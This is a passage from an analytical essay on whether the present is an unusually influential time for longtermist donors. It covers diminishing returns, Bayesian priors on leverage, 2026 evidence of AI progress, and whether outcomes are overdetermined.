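How much crowding matters depends on how quickly returns diminish. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, argued that in an area with many separate problems, total benefit should grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources put in. The standard example is a research field, and Cotton-Barratt also mentions lobbying for a range of related policies and successive improvements in an industry. Each doubling of resources then adds the same benefit but requires twice as many added resources as the doubling before.

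Suppose that 100 people are working on a problem, roughly Garfinkel's upper estimate for long-term AI work in 2018. News of rapid progress then raises the stakes tenfold and brings the number of workers to 10,000, a hundredfold increase. If S stands for the stakes and n for the number of workers,

total good done = S × ln(n),

and one more worker adds about S/n.

The total good the field does rises twentyfold, because S is ten times larger and ln(10,000) is twice ln(100). A newcomer's leverage, meaning the good that one more worker adds, falls to a tenth of what it was, because the higher stakes multiply it by ten and the larger number of workers divides it by a hundred.

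The same formula gives a rough idea of what Shulman meant about founding a field. A second worker who joins a field of one adds S × ln(2), or about 0.69 S. A worker who joins a field of 100 adds about 0.01 S, roughly a seventieth as much. The formula doesn't work for the first worker, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, and it leaves out the fixed costs that MacAskill mentioned. It probably overstates how much the earliest members of a field contribute.

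Returns may diminish more slowly or more quickly than this. In Trammell's formula for the value of the next dollar, h × x^(−η), an η of 1 corresponds to the logarithmic law. If the stakes (h) rise tenfold and the total effort (x) rises a hundredfold, the result depends heavily on η:

| How fast returns diminish (η) | What one more worker adds, compared with before |
|---|---|
| 0 (returns don't diminish) | 10 times as much |
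| 0.25 | About 3 times as much |
| 0.5 | The same |
| 1 (logarithmic) | A tenth as much |
| 1.5 | A hundredth as much |

An η of 0.5 is the break-even point. Anyone who believes that higher stakes have given newcomers more leverage, despite a hundredfold increase in effort, must therefore believe that returns diminish more slowly than that, or that newcomers can find a part of the problem where few people are working. The second belief is often reasonable. Ten thousand people may be working on AI risk while only five study a particular treaty, in which case the returns to a sixth person's work on the treaty are diminished by the work of five people, not ten thousand.

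A forecast that transformative AI is near can both raise the stakes and bring more people into the field. If everyone believes it at once, someone who joins late may have less leverage than before the forecast appeared. A donor who believes it before others do has more leverage for a while, because the stakes are higher and the field is still small.

Diminishing returns also affect how donors should divide money between periods. Shulman pointed out that under logarithmic returns, a period with opportunities ten times as good should get ten times the spending, but not all of it, because at that ratio the next dollar is worth the same in both periods. So even someone who expects the best opportunities to come later has reason to spend some money now. MacAskill also favoured a mixture, although he thought fixed costs might make it sensible to spend in larger bursts.

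### Whose beliefs and whose choices

These calculations assume that the good a person can do has a definite size. Mogensen argues that MacAskill's definition leaves that size unclear, because the definition refers to expected good, which depends on probabilities. If probabilities are degrees of belief, someone has to specify whose beliefs count.

MacAskill says that the expected good a person could do is judged by our own beliefs. Yet he argues that influence grows with knowledge, partly because people in earlier centuries knew too little to have much influence. Mogensen points out that these two positions conflict. Judged by our beliefs, even an unsuspecting acquaintance of Hitler in 1910 could have done an enormous amount of expected good, so ignorance would not have reduced that person's influence.

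Moral error raises a similar difficulty. On MacAskill's definition, influence depends on what people can do, yet he says moral progress is the most important reason people in 1600 had less influence than people today. A magistrate in 1600 who approved of torture could still have campaigned against it. The magistrate's opinions made the campaign unlikely but did not reduce the good it would have done.

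Mogensen considers a repair that an anonymous referee and Ben Eggleston suggested to him. To measure the influence of someone in the past:

1. Imagine that this person tries to do as much good as possible.
2. Use the person's own factual and moral beliefs to work out what they would choose to do.
3. Use our beliefs to estimate how much good that choice would do.

The magistrate, trying hard to do good, might decide to punish more heretics, which by our standards would do harm. The hunter-gatherer at a pivotal time would probably go hunting. The person in 1910 who foresaw Hitler's career still counts as influential, because they would have acted if they had been trying to do good. The repair therefore fits MacAskill's use of "influential", but it replaces what people could do with what they would do if they tried to do good.

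A person in the past who wanted to do the most good might have invested, but MacAskill's definition counts only direct spending. So we would also have to imagine people who wanted to do as much good as possible by direct spending alone. Mogensen finds this a rather unnatural aim to attribute to anyone, but he does not think the problem is obviously fatal.

A further difficulty, which Shulman noticed in 2019, is how much else to change about the person. Earlier periods had no longtermist movement, so the actual returns on longtermist strategies were zero. To ask what the returns would have been, we must first imagine longtermists in the past, and the result depends on what they bring with them. Shulman thought that a longtermist in 1600 should have supported the growth of science, which had a fair chance of shaping later centuries.

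MacAskill doubted that anyone in 1600 could have known this. Shulman answered that only a small circle holds longtermist views today, much as only a small circle held Francis Bacon's ideas about science in 1600. An unusually well-informed person now should therefore compare themselves with an unusually well-informed person then. This comparison is fair and narrows the gap between the periods, but by itself it doesn't determine how well-informed the imagined person should be.

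Most of these puzzles don't arise when living donors spend their own money, because they use the same beliefs to choose how to spend it and to estimate the value of that choice. But if they consider passing the money on, they have to predict what someone else would do with it, and they face the puzzles again.

### Where direct work ends and investment begins

Mogensen thinks the deepest problems lie in the distinction between direct spending and investment. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting impartial altruists as investment, yet he also says people in 1600 may have had one very good opportunity for direct work, which was to shape the values of their time, perhaps through religious institutions.

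This is not strictly a contradiction, because persuading people to abolish judicial torture changes their values without turning them into impartial altruists. But it is hard to see why these two kinds of persuasion should be treated differently. MacAskill's wording also leaves other cases open, such as spending money rather than time to recruit altruists, or giving existing altruists more power without adding to their number.

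One could define investment as any use of resources that aims at good results in the distant future instead of an immediate benefit. Mogensen observes that this would make the debate pointless for longtermists. Everything they do aims to benefit the distant future, so even work to prevent extinction next year would count as investment, and they would have no alternative to compare it with.

A participant in the 2019 discussion proposed a narrower test for what counts as investment. Saving money would count, because it helps later generations mainly through what people at some especially influential time will do with it. Preventing extinction would not, because it helps every later generation directly. The test separates these two cases well, but many real projects help in both ways. MacAskill made this point about spreading a religion or building a movement, which partly gives resources to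 future people and partly changes the course of events straight away.

In his claim about 1960, Shulman described building new fields as a way to reduce risks directly. But a field founded in 1960 would have done much of its good by training the people who worked in it decades later, which looks like investment. If it is, 1960 could have been an excellent time to be an altruist without being an influential time in MacAskill's sense.

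Even with a clear boundary, the definition would allow times to be compared either by how much good direct spending can do or by how much better direct spending is than investment. Suppose, with invented figures, that a unit of resources could do one unit of good in 1600 and can do ten today, whether spent directly or invested. Direct spending would be ten times as effective today as in 1600, but it would have no advantage over investment at either time.

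Mogensen believes that MacAskill compares only the value of direct spending at different times, although the choice between giving now and giving later depends on how much better direct spending is than investing. In the invented case, opportunities for direct spending improve over time, but the donor has no reason to prefer either spending or investing today, because the value of investing already includes whatever the later opportunities will be worth. By the same reasoning, a forecast of imminent AI that makes direct work more valuable is a reason to spend now only if it raises the value of investing by less.

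## How far signs of imminent AI raise the probability of high leverage

Someone who learns that transformative AI will probably arrive within a few years learns that they live in a remarkable time. How much this should raise their estimate of their own leverage depends partly on how probable high leverage was to begin with. MacAskill argues that the initial probability was so low that hardly any evidence could make high leverage likely.

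### The odds before any evidence

MacAskill starts from Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, under which you should treat yourself as a random pick from everyone who will ever live until you consider evidence about your own position. A random resident of Scotland has a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being one of the country's 100 funniest people, and MacAskill thinks the same reasoning applies to influence.

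He asks how likely a person is to be among the million most influential people ever. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance is one in a hundred million. If humanity settles even 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, there may be a trillion trillion people to come, which would make the chance one in a million trillion, roughly that of drawing a royal flush three times in a row.

Evidence changes these odds according to its Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false:

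odds after the evidence = odds before × Bayes factor.

Raising a probability from one in a hundred million to one in ten takes a Bayes factor of about ten million. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance has a factor of about 3, and statisticians regard a factor of 100 as decisive. When MacAskill wrote, the case for the hinge claim consisted of informal arguments rather than data, with little support from extrapolated trends or well-understood mechanisms. He saw no reason for such arguments to count for more than one good trial, let alone three million times as much.

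He also calls the claim "fishy", which is a stronger objection than calling it improbable. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10^68, but most orders give you no reason to doubt that the pack was shuffled. If the cards come out in perfect order, from the two to the ace of each suit, you have good reason to suspect that nobody shuffled them. A shuffle is as likely to produce that order as any other, but the perfect order also has a plausible alternative explanation.

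People who conclude that they are among the most influential ever to live may have reached that conclusion by reasoning badly. They can see the events of their own time more easily than those of the distant past or future. If they want the world to do more about extinction, they may also tend to overstate the danger. MacAskill quotes Li Si, a philosopher of the Qin dynasty, who urged his ruler to conquer the rival states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

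In his 2019 essay, MacAskill estimated how often such signs mislead people. If people at the hinge would certainly see signs of it, and people at other times would see equally convincing signs 1% of the time, the signs have a Bayes factor of 100. He thought 1% was conservative, since it allows for only one misleading century in the past 10,000 years. Early Christianity, the Reformation, the start of the industrial revolution and the world wars might all have looked decisive to people at the time. His prior that this is the most influential century was 1 in 100,000, and a factor of 100 raises it only to about 1 in 1,000.

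But this limit applies to a very broad kind of evidence, the impression that one's own age is decisive. People in many earlier ages had that impression, but none of them had machines that could do scientific research. More specific evidence can have a much larger Bayes factor, provided it is evidence of leverage and not just of rarity. The first Moon landing, for example, was unique but gave people in 1969 little extra power over the distant future.

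### Is the prior really so small?

MacAskill's figures assume that humanity has an enormous future. Mogensen objects that if the hinge claim includes this assumption, anyone who knew they lived at the hinge would also know that humanity survives, and so would have no reason to worry about extinction. But Parfit's hinge is a time when survival is in doubt. Mogensen therefore averages over futures of different sizes, including short ones.

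Let N be the number of people, in millions, who are alive now or will live later. If you knew N, your chance of being among the top million would be 1/N. Since you don't, your chance is the average of 1/N across possible futures, weighted by the probability of each. This average can be vastly larger than 1 divided by the average of N.

Mogensen supposes a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. If N is the number of people in millions, that possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, to the prior. If the remaining 90% goes to a future with a trillion trillion people, 1 divided by the average of N is only about one in a million trillion, smaller by 13 powers of ten.

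The correction is sound, but it helps the hinge claim less than one might expect from those 13 powers of ten. With a prior of 1 in 77,000, raising the probability to one in ten still takes a Bayes factor of about 8,600, and a factor of 100 raises it to only 0.13%. Nearly all of the larger prior also comes from the possibility that everyone soon dies. In that future, people can belong to the top million just by having more influence than most of their generation, even if none of them could have prevented the extinction.

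The prior grows much more if it covers only the times that matter to a donor. Mogensen points out that someone choosing between giving now and giving later needs to compare the present only with the future. *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?* considers only the next thousand years, because it may be impossible to pass money on for longer. If donors should spend during one 20-year period in that millennium and save the rest of the time, the prior chance that we live in that period is 1 in 50. A Bayes factor of about 5.4 is then enough to raise the chance to 1 in 10.

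MacAskill accepts that this comparison is the one that matters for action, but he thinks it also weakens the evidence. Civilisation is young, occupies one planet and is growing fast. These facts may distinguish the next few centuries from later millennia, but they do much less to distinguish the present from the year 2200.

Shlegeris (2020), in *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history*, makes a different objection. He agrees that the hinge claim is somewhat strange, but he thinks most of the strangeness comes from being early. If humanity has a vast future, people alive now are among the first tiny fraction of everyone who will ever live. About a tenth of all humans born so far are alive today. Living in the most influential century is therefore only about ten times as surprising as being among the first 100 billion people, and anyone who expects a long future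 already believes we are that early.

It is also unsurprising that early people have a lot of influence. When there were very few humans, a volcanic eruption might have killed them all. Shlegeris also finds it plausible that the danger falls once people have protective technology or have spread through space, as in the Time of Perils view. Someone who still finds the present too special to believe in should doubt that humanity is at the start of a long future, and suspect that the future is short, that they live in a simulation, or that they are badly confused.

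He also turns the argument against MacAskill's advice to invest. If money can grow for centuries, people who live early and save can do far more good than almost anyone else. A prior that rules out exceptional influence for people today should rule out that influence too.

In a reply to Shlegeris, *The outside-view argument (in response to your first argument)*, MacAskill said that he had stated the argument poorly in 2019. He had meant that it is improbable for humanity to have a very large future and for us also to be among its most influential people. A commenter named Lukas then worked out what happens to that improbability once people know that they are early. Suppose that 10^100 people will ever live, and consider the 10 billion most influential and the 100 billion earliest:

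P(influential, given early) = P(early, given influential) × 10^−90 / 10^−89 = P(early, given influential) / 10.

The astronomical numbers cancel, which leaves the question of what share of the most influential people live early. If half of them do, a random early person has a 5% chance of being one of them. MacAskill agreed with the calculation. He found it striking that, for someone who believes the hinge claim, our living early supports the claim much more than the familiar arguments about when advanced AI will come.

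Shulman thought that even this gave too much weight to earliness. Bacteria have outnumbered humans by more than 10^24 to one, but nobody has to explain why they are not a bacterium before assessing the risks of AI. Another participant in *The outside-view argument* said we need extremely strong evidence only that we live at a time that is plausibly the most influential, not that we are almost certainly the most influential people. They added that anyone who expects a long future already has extremely strong evidence of being early.

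In 2019, MacAskill put the chance that this is the most influential time at between 0.1% and 1%, after allowing for how early we are in history, fast growth and other considerations, though he said the range felt made up.

### From arrival to leverage

A similar calculation shows how much a forecast of AI can contribute. Let A stand for "transformative AI arrives soon", L for "present actors have very high leverage", and E for some evidence, such as a run of impressive test results. Suppose that E bears on L only through A. In other words, once you know whether transformative AI is about to arrive, the test results tell you nothing more about whether anyone can influence how it goes. Then

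P(L|E) = P(L|A) × P(A|E) + P(L|not A) × P(not A|E).

Here P(L|A) is the probability of high leverage if transformative AI arrives soon, and P(A|E) is the probability that it arrives soon, given the evidence. The result is an average of P(L|A) and P(L|not A), weighted by the probability of an early arrival. If P(L|A) is the larger of the two, stronger evidence of an early arrival raises the result, but evidence of this kind can raise it no higher than P(L|A), which it reaches when A is certain.

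The following figures are invented. They assume a 0.1% chance of high leverage if transformative AI does not arrive soon.

| Probability that transformative AI arrives soon | Probability of high leverage, if an early arrival would make it 20% | Probability of high leverage, if an early arrival would make it 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 10% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 18% | 0.9% |
| 100% | 20% | 1% |

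If P(L|A), the probability of high leverage given an early arrival, is 0.2, increasing the probability of an early arrival from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the probability of high leverage from 0.021 to 0.18. If P(L|A) is 0.01, the same increase raises the probability of high leverage only from 0.002 to 0.009. If high leverage were less likely with an early arrival than without one, good evidence of an early arrival would lower the probability of high leverage.

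People who already expect transformative AI have the least to gain from further signs of it. High leverage together with an early arrival cannot be more probable than high leverage alone, so

P(L|A) = P(L and A) / P(A) ≤ P(L) / P(A).

Someone who gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving early can therefore at most double their probability of high leverage by becoming certain that it will arrive early.

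Combined with MacAskill's prior, this inequality also appears to make high leverage very unlikely even if transformative AI arrives. If P(L) is one in a hundred million and P(A) is 10%, then P(L|A) is at most one in ten million. Counting future people would be enough to show that the arrival of transformative AI gives almost nobody high leverage, whatever anyone learned about AI itself.

The mistake is to combine two probabilities that rest on different information. The 10% is the estimate of someone who knows what year it is and what computers can do, while the one in a hundred million is for someone who doesn't know which century they live in. That person should also think it very improbable that they live at the arrival of transformative AI.

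Suppose, using MacAskill's 2019 figures, that there will be 100,000 centuries, that exactly one is the most influential, and that transformative AI arrives in exactly one. For someone who has no idea which century they are in, P(L) and P(A) are both 1 in 100,000. Their ratio is 1, so P(L|A) equals P(A|L), the chance that the most influential century is also the one in which transformative AI arrives. That chance could be anything from 0 to 1.

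If you think P(L|A) is 20%, then learning that you live in the century when AI arrives should raise your probability of L from 1 in 100,000 to 20%. That is a Bayes factor of about 25,000, far above the limit of 100 that MacAskill put on signs of a hinge in general. If you think P(L|A) is 1%, you should end up at 1%. Either way, a tiny prior on L is compatible with a sizeable P(L|A) only because living at the arrival of AI was itself so improbable. Once you know that you do live then, you have overcome most of the low prior on L, and whether A leads to L is an ordinary open question.

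Signs of imminent AI remove only part of the improbability that a particular person is highly influential. If a hundred trillion people are to come and 8 billion are alive when AI arrives, learning that you are one of the 8 billion raises your chance of being among the million most influential people from one in a hundred million to at most 1 in 8,000, because only a million of the 8 billion can be in that group. Any further increase has to come from evidence about your own position. A donor with money to spend, access to researchers and an interest in the long-run future has better odds than a random member of the 8 billion if those advantages are real, but a forecast of AI is not evidence that they are.

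So P(L|A) has to be estimated separately. It could be low because the outcome is already settled, or because competition between developers leaves each of them little room to act differently.

### The evidence on arrival in late 2026

MacAskill's complaint about informal arguments covered the whole case for the hinge claim, but the part about the arrival of AI now has a good deal of data behind it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past results on four measures of AI capabilities, then checked how well each curve predicted results that had been held back. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence that progress had sped up, thanks to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

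The most detailed evidence from inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks interviewing about fifteen employees of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, and studying internal data on models, computing power and staffing. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

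Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, lists several reasons for caution. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and was only 1.4 times when it included models from other developers. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent messier work. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If that is right, it is evidence that transformative AI will arrive early, both because progress is fast and because its main cause is likely to grow stronger.

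A second line of evidence is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, released the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed them for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

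The jump may have a less dramatic cause than AI speeding up its own development. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem, two years of ordinary human research and a backlog of unused computing power took effect together. gw is not certain of this explanation, but thinks it should be preferred unless a better one is found. If it is correct, some of the fall in loss will not repeat, and extending the new line into 2027 would be a mistake.

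Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose losses were about the same. GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capabilities, and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed the forecasts very little but reported somewhat more confidence in them.

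The group made a much bigger change in November, in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. Anyone who has already taken METR's findings into account therefore risks counting much the same evidence twice.

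Other researchers expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

These forecasts are about somewhat different events, but we can use 20% and 65% as low and high estimates of P(A) in the same invented example. If P(L|A) is 0.2, the probability of high leverage is about 4% on the low estimate and 13% on the high one. If P(L|A) is 0.01, those figures fall to about 0.3% and 0.7%. The disagreement about dates changes the answer by a factor of two or three, while the choice between the two values of P(L|A) changes it by a factor of 15 or more. Forecasters have spent years refining their estimates of P(A), but P(L|A) has received far less attention.

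### Findings that bear on leverage directly

The formula assumes that evidence affects the probability of high leverage only by changing the probability that transformative AI is imminent. This is a fair assumption for a benchmark score or a loss curve, but some of the documents that report them also contain evidence about what people can change.

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, even though they might help competitors, because he wanted to help developers agree on shared safety measures. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by releasing the corresponding curve for Anthropic. He describes Pachocki's proposal as a series of common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that each company would commit not to cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

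The curves are evidence about A. Two rival companies released them and are discussing limits, which is evidence about L because it suggests that senior people at both companies think they could choose the pace of development. This evidence is not very strong, because a proposal is much less than an agreement. Kaplan also sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. According to Lorica's summary, companies might put more effort into reinforcement learning instead, or use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

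Outside reviewers from METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, a leading AI developer, and then published conclusions that the company might not have liked. In their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. This suggests that a small group with the right access can check a developer's judgement on an important question, which would give the group considerable leverage if the developer or a government acts on its findings.

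The assessment is less encouraging for everyone else. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Leverage depends on knowledge, so if only a few companies know the most useful facts about the transition, an outside donor may know that A is likely but not which project would help.

The estimate that AI accounts for most of the acceleration also matters for leverage. If AI does a growing share of the research, one more human researcher may add less than before. But a donor might be able to buy AI labour for safety research, and each dollar would then pay for more of it. METR's figure doesn't show which effect is larger.

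Even fairly weak direct evidence about leverage can raise the probability of high leverage more than any amount of evidence about arrival. In the pessimistic case from the example, the chance of an early arrival is 50% and P(L|A) is 0.01. Becoming certain that AI will arrive soon would raise the probability of high leverage from about 0.6% to 1%. Suppose instead that we learn something five times more probable if present actors have high leverage in an early transition than if they don't, such as that companies stopped at a limit they had agreed on. P(L|A) then rises from 1% to almost 5%, and the overall probability of high leverage rises to about 2.5%, with no change in the forecast of when AI arrives.

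### Fast technical change

A very general reason P(L|A) might be high is that technology is changing fast. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument that the present is unusually influential. The world economy grows by about 3.5% a year, which cannot continue for long on a historical scale. Even at 2% a year, after 10,000 years the economy would produce 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. The present therefore belongs to a brief and very unusual period. If there is even a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually high growth, there is at least a 10% chance that we live in the most influential 10,000 years.

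As in the calculation about centuries, the answer depends on where the most influential time is likely to fall. MacAskill also gives a reason it might fall in a period of fast growth. If the long-run future depends on how people handle a few critical technologies, such as AI or especially dangerous weapons, a civilisation that invents things faster is more likely to reach one of them in any given century.

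But 10,000 years is far too long a period for a donor who has to act this decade. If the 10% were spread evenly over it, any one decade would have a 1 in 10,000 chance. Good evidence about when AI will arrive is most useful for narrowing this period. If AI is the critical technology, METR's findings and the shorter forecasts move much of the probability from some unknown time in the coming millennia to the next few years. They cannot show that AI is the critical technology, or that people will be able to affect what happens when it arrives.

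MacAskill also argues that fast change takes away one of the main advantages of people who care about the distant future. In a stable world, they can plan and fund projects whose benefits take a very long time to arrive. Most other people care mainly about their own lifetimes and neglect such projects, so the best ones are still available. When technology is changing quickly, the success of long-term plans depends on inventions that nobody can predict.

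The acceleration at Anthropic gives a rough idea of the difficulty. If a field moves twice as fast, a five-year research programme begun today will end in conditions that would previously have taken ten years to arrive, and its original questions may no longer matter. A test of a model due for release next month would lose much less of its relevance. Fast change could therefore raise the value of work that produces results quickly and lower the value of slower work. A single figure for P(L|A) may hide large differences between the projects a donor could choose.

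## Outcomes that present actors could not change

An outcome is overdetermined for a group of people if it would happen whichever of their real options they chose. If AI will go equally well or badly whatever anyone alive now does, then P(L|A), the probability of high leverage given an early arrival, is close to zero. In that case, no forecast of the arrival date could raise anyone's leverage.

Whether an outcome is overdetermined depends on who is acting. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) describes a campaign for a city council bill. In one version, the council members are undecided and will listen to their constituents. In another, the mayor has already taken a strong position and most members will follow it, but the campaigner doesn't know which side the mayor is on. The campaigner may give the bill even odds in both cases, but lobbying council members will achieve much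 less in the second. In that case, the result is nearly overdetermined for the campaigner but not for the mayor, who could reverse it by changing position.

Similarly, an engineer who resigns from an AI company will not prevent transformative AI, and a whole company that closes may not either, if its competitors carry on. All the leading developers and their governments, acting together, probably could prevent it for a while. Transformative AI can therefore be inevitable for the engineer but not for the larger group. However, an option gives the group leverage only if the group could actually carry it out. If nobody could get every government to agree to destroy its computer chips, no one has leverage from that option, even though it would stop AI.

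The arrival of transformative AI may be overdetermined while its form, who controls it and the values it acts on are still open. On Brian Arthur's imaginary island, cars had arrived to stay, but drivers could still have settled on either side of the road.

### Independent inventors

The main evidence that some technologies are bound to arrive is that inventors working separately often reach the same result. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray submitted patent applications for the telephone at almost the same time. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 such cases in "Are inventions inevitable?"

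The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. He added that this idea was itself an example, because people had been rediscovering it for centuries. In an earlier paper, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he even suggested that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples". On this view, a discovery made by only one person is the exception that needs explaining. Many of Henry Cavendish's findings were unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again.

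But Merton warned that if funders tried to avoid duplication by supporting only one or two groups, a discovery might become "anything but inevitable", at least for some years. Historians usually know who solved a problem but not how many others tried and failed, so nobody knows how many researchers it takes to make success likely within a given time.

Lists of famous coincidences show that independent discovery happens, but not how often. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure its frequency. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the chance of being beaten at some point during a project was about 2.5%. In structural biology, where researchers deposit their results in a confidential database before publication, two teams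 had independently worked on 2.9% of proteins. Among American patents, the rate of independent discovery was about 0.02%.

Clancy uses these figures to estimate what would happen if a researcher dropped an idea. If somebody else has a 2–3% chance of publishing it each year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will have done so after twenty years. But ideas that look important attract far more people. The most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. If the yearly chance is 10%, the chance that nobody publishes the idea within twenty years falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that the broad course of science and technology is robust, but its finer details are not.

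Wars have provided a rough test of this. After the First World War broke out, scientists' citations of work from the other side fell by 85%, and the topics the two sides studied drifted further apart each year. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole subfields that Americans had hardly touched. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for twenty years when he found that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on similar ones. Yet Clancy sees no clear sign that the end of this isolation transformed the quality of mathematics. Perhaps both sides had already found the most important ideas, or those ideas had crossed the Iron Curtain anyway.

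*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025), a much larger study, reaches a more deterministic conclusion. It treats papers as versions of the same discovery if they independently displace the same older reference in later citations, and by this measure it finds that breakthroughs come in multiples. The measure is open to doubt because two papers can displace the same reference without making the same discovery. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026), a critique of a different study based on the same index, also argues that the index detects changes in citation habits, which can happen without a breakthrough. Clancy's figures are a safer guide, although most of them describe ordinary ideas rather than the most important ones.

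Many companies and governments already expect transformative AI to be enormously important, so no single researcher or company is likely to be able to prevent its arrival. They may still affect when it arrives. Merton thought that a scientific genius makes discoveries that a considerable number of lesser scientists would eventually make between them, so without the genius the discoveries would come later.

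Independent discovery gives much less reason to think that the details of AI are overdetermined. These details include the goals developers train into their systems, the methods they use to check those goals and the rules governments impose. Clancy thinks the most fragile discoveries are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them. If a crucial safety method is like this, its discoverer could have a great deal of leverage, but a donor would find it hard to choose the right project because its importance would not yet be clear.

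### Problems that are nearly solved or nearly hopeless

Extra effort also achieves little if success is already almost certain or almost impossible. Forethought models this with an S-shaped curve. Let p be the probability of a good outcome. The odds are p/(1 − p), and the model uses their logarithm, the log-odds. A unit of effort raises the log-odds by a fixed amount, α, whatever the starting point:

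p = 1 / (1 + e^−(B + αE)),

where B is the log-odds without any extra effort and E is the amount of extra effort. The gain in probability from one more unit is then about

α × p(1 − p).

Suppose α is 0.1. If p is 0.5, one more unit of effort adds about 2.5 percentage points to the chance of success. If p is 0.99 or 0.01, the same effort adds only about 0.1 points.

Usually nobody knows p. In that case,

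expected gain = α × [average p × (1 − average p) − variance of p].

The variance measures how widely guesses about p are spread. For a given average, more uncertainty about p means less expected gain. In the council example, if undecided members give the bill a 50% chance, one unit of lobbying adds 2.5 percentage points. If the mayor's decision has instead made the true chance either 99% or 1%, with equal probability, the average is still 50%. But the variance is 0.24, which cancels nearly all of the 0.25 in the formula, so lobbying adds only 0.1 percentage points.

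Somebody who gives AI an even chance of going well may or may not believe that people can affect the result. They may think that many decisions could still tip it either way, or they may think that aligning AI is either very easy or practically impossible, and not know which.

Forethought applies the model to "flourishing", meaning that a civilisation that survives goes on to achieve a future nearly as good as possible. One can picture p as the share of surviving civilisations that would flourish if history were rerun many times from today with unnoticeably small differences. Forethought thinks this share is probably close to zero, but gives about a 10% chance to values between 0.1 and 0.95, and a small chance to values near 1. This uncertainty reduces the expected gain from effort by about 60% compared with being sure of p.

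The reduction is smaller for work on survival because people know more about p in that case. Nuclear near misses are evidence that survival was never guaranteed, and humanity's ability to survive with its present technology shows that survival isn't hopeless. By this estimate, the reduction about doubles how promising work on survival is relative to work on flourishing.

A loss of 60% is surprisingly modest for an outcome that looks almost predetermined, as the essay remarks. To see why in a simpler case, suppose there is a 90% chance that a good future is impossible and a 10% chance that p is 0.5. With α at 0.1, a unit of effort adds 2.5 percentage points if p is 0.5 and nothing otherwise, or 0.25 points on average. Someone certain that p was 5%, which is the same average, would expect to add about 0.48 points. Even a 90% chance that nothing can be done therefore reduces the expected gain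 by only about half. The 25-fold loss in the council example requires near certainty that the outcome is settled one way or the other.

The model also depends on α, which varies enormously between problems and between people. A friend of the mayor may shift the odds a hundred times as much as someone handing out leaflets. Across the problems that people analyse, though, the range may be narrower. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* measures tractability as the share of a problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve, and estimates that in practice it varies by a factor of 100 to 1,000. A problem's importance and the number of people already working on it can vary far more.

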